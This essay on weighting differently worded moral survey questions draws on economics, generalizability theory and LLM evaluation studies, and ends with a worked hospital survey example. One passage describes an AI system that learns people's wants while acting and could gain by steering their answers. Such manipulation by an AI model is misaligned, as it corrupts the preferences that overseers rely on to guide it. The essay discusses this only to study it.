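Both pairs of economists developed their methods for choices that affect the chooser. Bernheim defers to people's choices because he regards each person as the best judge of their own well-being, provided that they understand the options. He sets aside moral objections to people's aims. Nobody has the same authority over whether 600 strangers should face a gamble. Agreement across framings shows that a moral verdict does not depend on the wording, but it gives less reason to accept the verdict than it would if people were choosing for themselves.

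Random assignment makes frame exogeneity easy to satisfy in moral experiments, but frame separability is more doubtful, because people may treat the wording as evidence about the case. Goldin and Reck considered a similar worry about pensions, that employees might take automatic enrolment as advice. They point out that if employees had done so, those who had joined under the old rules would have moved their contributions to the new default rate, and they did not. A moral experiment would need a similar check on what readers infer from each wording.

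Bernheim also questions Goldin and Reck's assumption that each person has a single set of preferences. If people form a new moral judgment under each framing, an inconsistent person may have no underlying verdict for the analyst to recover. Goldin and Reck accept that in that case the analysis should cover only the consistent people. But then the method gives no reason to think that the consistent people's verdict represents everyone.

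People whose moral verdicts stay the same across wordings may well be unrepresentative. Suppose that 20% of people reject an action because of a strict rule, 10% always accept it, and the other 70% weigh the consequences and are swayed by the wording. Only a third of the consistent judges accept the action, but if 60% of those swayed by the wording would accept it on reflection, 52% of the whole population would. Researchers could try to make more people consistent by giving them time to think, but the 15-second delay in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study did not reduce the effect of order.

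Moral framings may also push people in different directions, as the wording about girls, boys and maths apparently did in Holmes and colleagues' experiment. We could find out who is consistent, without assuming monotonicity, by asking each person about both wordings, but the first answer might influence the second.

With language models, separate requests avoid that influence. Researchers can then count how many models give the same majority verdict under every framing, without using Goldin and Reck's formula. The formula makes less sense for repeated answers from a single model. If a model endorses an option 22% of the time under one framing and 72% under another, those answers do not come from separate judges, some of whom are consistent.

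Even when researchers can identify the consistent judges, those judges may be wrong. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their method fails when people make the same mistake under every framing, for example when everyone in a group ignores the default but is too impatient. The maths experiment suggests a moral counterpart, since about 30% of people chose boys as naturally more skilled even under the wording less favourable to that answer. If the framing pushed everyone in the same direction, these people would choose boys under both wordings and count as consistent judges, although the report they had just read said that girls and boys do equally well.

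## Is any weighting principled?

An analyst who needs a single figure has to choose a weighting and defend it. People who call a weighting "principled" may mean any of several things, which call for separate tests:

- *Unaffected by copies*: adding a near-copy of a wording does not change the averaged verdict.
- *Unaffected by relabelling*: renaming the framings, or listing them in another order, does not change it.
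- *Hard to manipulate*: someone who wants a particular verdict cannot get it by influencing the weights.
- *Suited to a purpose*: the average answers the question that the analyst set out to answer.
- *Acceptable on reflection*: the people whose judgments go into the average would accept the weights after thinking about them.

| Test | Equal weighting | Usage weighting | Expert-designed set |
|---|---|---|---|
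| Unaffected by copies | No. Each copy adds to the weight of its kind. | Yes, if the analyst counts framings. Copies then share one frequency. | Partly. Experts can merge copies they notice, but like-minded experts act as copies. |
| Unaffected by relabelling | Yes. Every framing has the same weight. | Yes. A framing keeps its frequency under any name. | Uncertain. Experts may judge the same drafts differently in another order. |
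| Hard to manipulate | Partly. Nobody can tune the weights, but someone writes the list. | Partly. Old records are safe, but a campaign can change current usage. | Partly. Whoever appoints the experts has influence. |
| Suited to a purpose | Yes, for averaging over interchangeable wordings. | Yes, for predicting answers in the population counted. | Yes, for deciding which facts a fair question must state. |
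| Acceptable on reflection | Doubtful if one kind of wording fills the list. | Doubtful for people whose opponents do most of the talking. | Depends on whether people trust the experts. |

No column passes every test. A rule that sets the weights from the list alone cannot pass even the first two, as the proof about copies showed.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) suggests a more exact version of the manipulation test. It considers an AI system that acts on what it has learned about people's wants while it is still learning, and so could gain by steering their answers. The learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the result depends only on facts outside the system's control. It is *unriggable* if the system cannot push the result towards the one it prefers. An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, but the reverse need not hold.

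The same distinction applies to weights. Weights based on records from before a dispute began are uninfluenceable, because nobody can change those records now. Suppose instead that an analyst tosses a coin to choose between two weightings, one giving an option 47% and the other 55%. A lobbyist who can demand a second toss before seeing the first can affect which weighting the analyst uses, but the option's chance of winning stays at one half. If the lobbyist can see the first result before demanding another toss, that chance rises to three quarters. Fixing the weights before anyone sees the answers prevents this.

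### Weights that follow from the purpose

The best argument that a weighting can be principled is that the weights help define what the analyst is measuring. Suppose a school has one class of 10 students and another of 30. The average class has 20 students, but the average student is in a class of 25. Both figures are correct. The first weights each class equally and the second weights each student equally, so the right one to use depends on what the analyst wants to find out.

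Psychologists developed a similar idea in *generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. A test score is one of many that might have served equally well, because the examiner could have chosen other questions, another marker or another day. The *universe of generalization* is the set of conditions over which someone wants to draw a conclusion. A person's *universe score* is something like "the person's mean score over all acceptable observations", in a passage that Shavelson and Webb (1981) quote in *Generalizability Theory: 1973-1980*. Shavelson and Webb explain that the theory avoids the term "true score" because different decision-makers may want to generalize to different universes.

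Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, illustrates this with an invented test of writing. Each person writes three essays on set topics, and two raters mark them all. An investigator called Smith wants to know how well people write on topics of this kind in general. Another, called Jones, cares only about these three topics. They use the same data, in which the variance of the average scores has three relevant parts:

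- 0.25 comes from differences in people's general writing ability.
- 0.05 comes from some people doing better on these particular topics than on others.
- 0.04 comes from the raters and from unexplained variation.

Smith counts the 0.05 as error because other topics would have favoured other people, so the share of the variance that reflects what Smith wants to measure is 0.25/0.34, or 0.74. For Jones, doing well on these topics is part of what the test should measure, so the share is 0.30/0.34, or 0.88. Jones's result is more reliable only because it is limited to these topics, and Jones cannot infer anything about others. Brennan says that the investigator decides which conditions to include, and that the choice isn't invalid just because others find it irrelevant to their own concerns.

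Wordings of a moral case correspond to Smith's topics. Someone who cares only about the lives-saved wording of the disease problem can correctly report that 72% choose the sure option, with no error from wording. But that error is zero by definition, and the figure can't be used to predict how people would answer a different wording.

Naming a universe does not always determine the weights. "All acceptable observations" specifies which wordings to include, but an average also depends on how often each one occurs. A plain mean over the acceptable wordings weights them equally, so it is still sensitive to copies. The purpose must therefore determine how to weight the wordings as well as which ones to include.

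### When equal weights are the best estimate

The theory usually treats the conditions in a study as a random sample from the universe. Jane Loevinger objected in 1965 that experts almost always choose the test items, and that drawing a random sample requires some way of indexing the whole population. Shavelson and Webb reply with the statistician Bruno de Finetti's idea of *exchangeability*. On this view, analysts can treat hand-picked wordings as a random sample if swapping them for other members of the universe would not change what they expect to find.

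Exchangeability gives equal weights a real justification. Suppose that every p_f has the same expected value and the same variance s², and that any two have the same covariance c. Every weighting then has the right average in the long run, and its variance is

Var V(w) = c + (s² − c) Σ_f w_f²

Equal weighting gives the most precise estimate, because the sum of the squared weights is smallest when every weight is 1/n. This could justify equal weights on ten light paraphrases if we have no idea which will get the most endorsement, but not on "saved" and "die", because we already know which of the two makes the sure option more popular.

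Researchers applying the theory to language models have tried to define when wordings are exchangeable. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires all variants of a prompt to measure the same thing, with the same task, answer format and amount of reasoning. Averaging over more variants reduces the error from wording, but not the effect of a choice that stays fixed, such as the model used. The paper recommends reporting how much the result changes with such choices alongside the main estimate.

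Few studies state the universe of prompts they sample from. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) does, treating its three families of prompts as a sample of the strategies that people commonly use. Three families are a small, hand-picked sample, so readers can dispute that description, but they know what the average is meant to represent. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines a method that uses contrasting prompts to find a pattern in a model's internal activity that tracks whether the model is being tested. Here, the instruction to use "a prompt that announces an evaluation" fits a large family of prompts, with no rule for choosing among them. The freedom that published descriptions leave in reconstructing the method was the largest single source of variation that the study measured.

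A handful of wordings also gives a poor estimate of how much wording matters across a large set of possible wordings. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) simulated 200 studies of a model that grades answers, each with three phrasings of the grading instructions. Even when the grades were completely stable under any one phrasing, their estimated dependability (on a scale from 0 to 1) ranged from 0.67 to 0.99 across the middle 90% of studies.

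An analyst who doesn't want to choose a purpose can use a statistical method to find the weights that make the combined score as reliable as possible. Shavelson and Webb prefer weights from theory or practical use, because the most reliable combination may have no useful meaning. With framings, maximising reliability could favour a wording just because people answer it in a stable way, and a heavily biased wording can produce very stable answers.

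### Predicting answers and isolating causes

If the purpose is to predict how often a deployed model will endorse an option, the universe consists of the requests the model will receive, and each framing should be weighted by how often it is used. These weights can be extremely unequal. A company that has a model review complaints with one fixed set of instructions should give those instructions all the weight, because it uses no others. If the company instead wants to know how badly the model could behave for some user, it needs the least favourable p_f rather than an average.

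Researchers who want to know whether one fact affects a model's answers need a different distribution. They often change only that fact, such as a patient's gender, and count how many answers change. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that this count means little until we know how many answers would change after a harmless rewording. On 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers when they changed the patient's gender and 14.1% when they paraphrased a sentence instead, a difference that could easily be chance.

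The comparison depends on which harmless rewordings the researchers use. When a Llama model answered one question about whether patients could manage at home, paraphrases that altered 5% of the text changed 6% of its answers, and paraphrases that altered 60% changed 14%. The same change of gender could therefore look important compared with light paraphrases but not with heavy ones. Yang and colleagues used paraphrases that altered as much text as the change they were testing. They call the choice of reference distribution "analysis specific" and compare it to choosing the control condition in an experiment.

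Their reanalysis of an earlier medical study shows how much the choice of control can matter. They tested 24 combinations of model, question and change to the text. In 14 of these, the change affected the answers more than rerunning the same prompt did, but in 12 of those 14, its effect was indistinguishable from that of paraphrasing. Both comparisons are legitimate, since repeated runs show whether the change had any effect and paraphrases show whether it had more effect than an ordinary change of the same size.

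Matching the amount of altered text is principled for this purpose because it removes one alternative explanation for the effect. References other than paraphrases are possible, and Yang and colleagues also tried adding an irrelevant sentence. They concede that no rewording of a medical case is certain to preserve its meaning. If some paraphrases did change the meaning, the comparison was too strict and may have hidden real effects. Their method compares effect sizes and does not produce a moral verdict, but it supports the view that a distribution of wordings needs a stated purpose.

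### Does learning what people value fix the weights?

The argument from purpose is weaker when the aim is to learn what people value, because no set of future requests defines the universe of wordings to average over. A natural proposal is to ask what people would say under ideal questioning, with all the relevant facts, plenty of time and no pressure. If wording then made no difference to anyone's answer, the weights would not matter.

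But answers under ideal questioning may also depend on wording and order. Someone has to present the facts in some sequence and raise one consideration before another. If p*_r is the endorsement rate after ideal questioning that follows route r, the result is

V* = Σ_r u_r p*_r

and the analyst now needs weights u_r for the routes. More information may not help, because it tells people what will happen if a doctor breaks a promise, and they may still be unsure how much a promise matters.

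In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong uses a US survey from around 1950 to argue that this problem is common. Only 36% agreed that communist journalists should be free to report from the United States when that question came first. When it came after a question about American journalists in the Soviet Union, 73% agreed. Weighting the two orders equally gives 54.5% agreement, but the verdict reverses if the less favourable order gets more than about 1.6 times the weight of the other.

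Thinking of a principle would not obviously settle the matter. When people were asked about American journalists first, 90% supported their freedom to report, and many then seem to have extended the same freedom to communists. When people were asked about communists first, support for the American journalists fell to 66%. A belief in equal treatment could explain both shifts, since it is consistent with admitting both groups or excluding both, and the order of the questions may determine which people choose.

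Armstrong concludes that most of these people had no settled view, so asking for their "true" values is the wrong question. Turning such values into a definite answer requires choices that are themselves value judgments. Armstrong's example is whether people's behaviour when drunk reveals what they really value. Someone has to decide whether that behaviour should count, and will probably decide while sober. An analyst who gives all the weight to calm, well-informed answers is making the same kind of choice.

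### Replies to the objection

One reply is to limit how far the questioning can change the person. To do this, Armstrong proposes in *One-step hypothetical preferences* to define people's preferences by how they would react to brief hypothetical questions, each the first such question within a short period, such as a week. Armstrong expects some answers to contradict each other, depending on phrasing and timing, but argues that the pattern of contradictions is informative.

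This reply deals with order better than with wording. Every answer would be a first answer, but the analyst would still need to combine the answers to different phrasings. It also assumes that early answers are better. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, warns that one or two questions about a violin would change the owner's attitude to it and taint any later answers. A reader asked whether the original answers might be the tainted ones, since people may have thought more about the subject by the time they give the later ones.

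Another reply is that the weights need not be exactly right. *Models of preferences in distant situations* considers whether an AI system should follow a person's present preferences, which may not suit a very different future, or the preferences the person would have in that future, which the system could influence. It argues that a good method should reach an acceptable outcome whichever it puts first. This is a goal that a given method may not meet. It is also easier to meet when many outcomes are acceptable than in a yes-or-no case close to the threshold.

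Defenders of ideal questioning can also hope that the routes converge, so that people who start from different wordings reach the same verdicts. The philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study showed no such tendency, but a 15-second pause is far from ideal conditions. Even without full convergence, nearly all routes might agree in the clearer cases, leaving only the less clear ones open.

### Letting people choose the weights

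If ideal questioning does not reveal the weights, the people whose judgments go into the average could choose them. But their choice may depend on the framing they have seen. Suppose people who read the "saved" version of the disease problem would on average give the "saved" wording 70% of the weight, while people who read the "die" version would give it 40%. If the two groups count equally, the "saved" wording gets 55% of the weight, and the sure option loses with 49.5%.

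But these people have just said that the two wordings should not count equally. If we apply their 55% to the two groups' own answers about the weights, the "saved" wording gets

0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.565

The sure option now gets 50.25% and narrowly wins. Repeating the step moves the weight towards the value w that reproduces itself:

w = 0.70w + 0.40(1 − w)

This gives w = 4/7, or about 57%, and the sure option gets 50.6%. So the verdict depends on whether the analyst stops after one round or continues.

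One reason to continue is that 4/7 is the only weight that the people consulted would endorse when their opinions are combined using that same weight. Every finite set of wordings has a weighting with this property, and it is unique if the readers of each framing give every framing at least some weight. Mathematicians call it the *stationary distribution* of a Markov chain.

Self-endorsement does not prove that the weights are right. If the readers of each wording gave all the weight to their own version, every possible weighting would endorse itself. People who have been misled can also endorse the process that misled them. The regress that Bernheim and Rangel described also remains, since the question about weights needs a wording too. The procedure is best understood as a fair way to choose weights rather than a way to discover existing ones. That may be enough for a public decision, where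 the people affected have a right to a say in how their judgments are combined.

### A reporting procedure, worked on one dilemma

A dying man has asked his doctor to keep his debts secret. His daughter can protect her house from his creditors only if she learns about the debts now. A hospital wants to know whether most local adults think the doctor should tell her. An invented survey shows how an analyst could report the answer.

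Before collecting any answers, the analyst publishes the following plan:

1. *Purpose.* The survey should show what local adults think about the case when each description of the outcome gets a fair hearing. It is not a forecast of how they would answer a newspaper poll.
2. *Wording set.* There are two descriptions, "if the doctor tells her, she will keep her house" and "if the doctor stays silent, she will lose her house". Each appears with telling listed first and with silence listed first. Every version includes the same background facts.
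3. *Weights.* The two orders get equal weight because they form a mirrored pair. The two descriptions also get equal weight, but symmetry does not require this, so the analyst accepts any split between 40:60 and 60:40.
4. *Decision rule.* Telling the daughter counts as endorsed if V is above one half for every accepted split, after allowing for sampling error.

The analyst then randomly assigns 400 people to each framing and publishes every frame-specific verdict:

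| Description | Option listed first | p_f for telling her |
|---|---|---|
| She will keep her house | Tell | 0.48 |
| She will keep her house | Stay silent | 0.36 |
| She will lose her house | Tell | 0.72 |
| She will lose her house | Stay silent | 0.60 |

With equal weights, V is 0.54, so a small majority favours telling her. The framings above one half exceed it by a total of 0.32, and those below fall short by a total of 0.16. The reversal ratio is therefore 2, meaning the verdict reverses once the "keep" framings get more than twice the weight of the "lose" framings.

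Across all possible weightings, V could be anything from 0.36 to 0.72. The planned limits narrow this considerably. The average of the two orders is 0.42 for the "keep" description and 0.66 for the "lose" description. If the "lose" description gets a weight of u,

V = 0.42 + 0.24u

As u rises from 0.4 to 0.6, V rises from 0.516 to 0.564. Every accepted weighting favours telling her, but at u = 0.4 the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.54. Under the decision rule, the analyst has to report that the survey leans towards telling her but doesn't settle the question. With the same shares, about 920 people per framing would have been enough to settle it.

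The analyst should also say that the range covers only these four framings, which are too few to show how people would respond to wordings in general. It also covers only choices between two options, so the analyst could repeat the survey with a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" and report the result separately.

Because the table gives every p_f, readers with another purpose can apply their own weights. Suppose a local newspaper plans a poll on the case, and 80% of its coverage describes the daughter as keeping her house. If the poll uses the two descriptions in the same proportions as the coverage and balances the order, the editor should expect 0.42 + 0.24 × 0.2, or about 47%, in favour of telling her. This is consistent with the hospital's 54%, because the two figures are for different mixes of questions.
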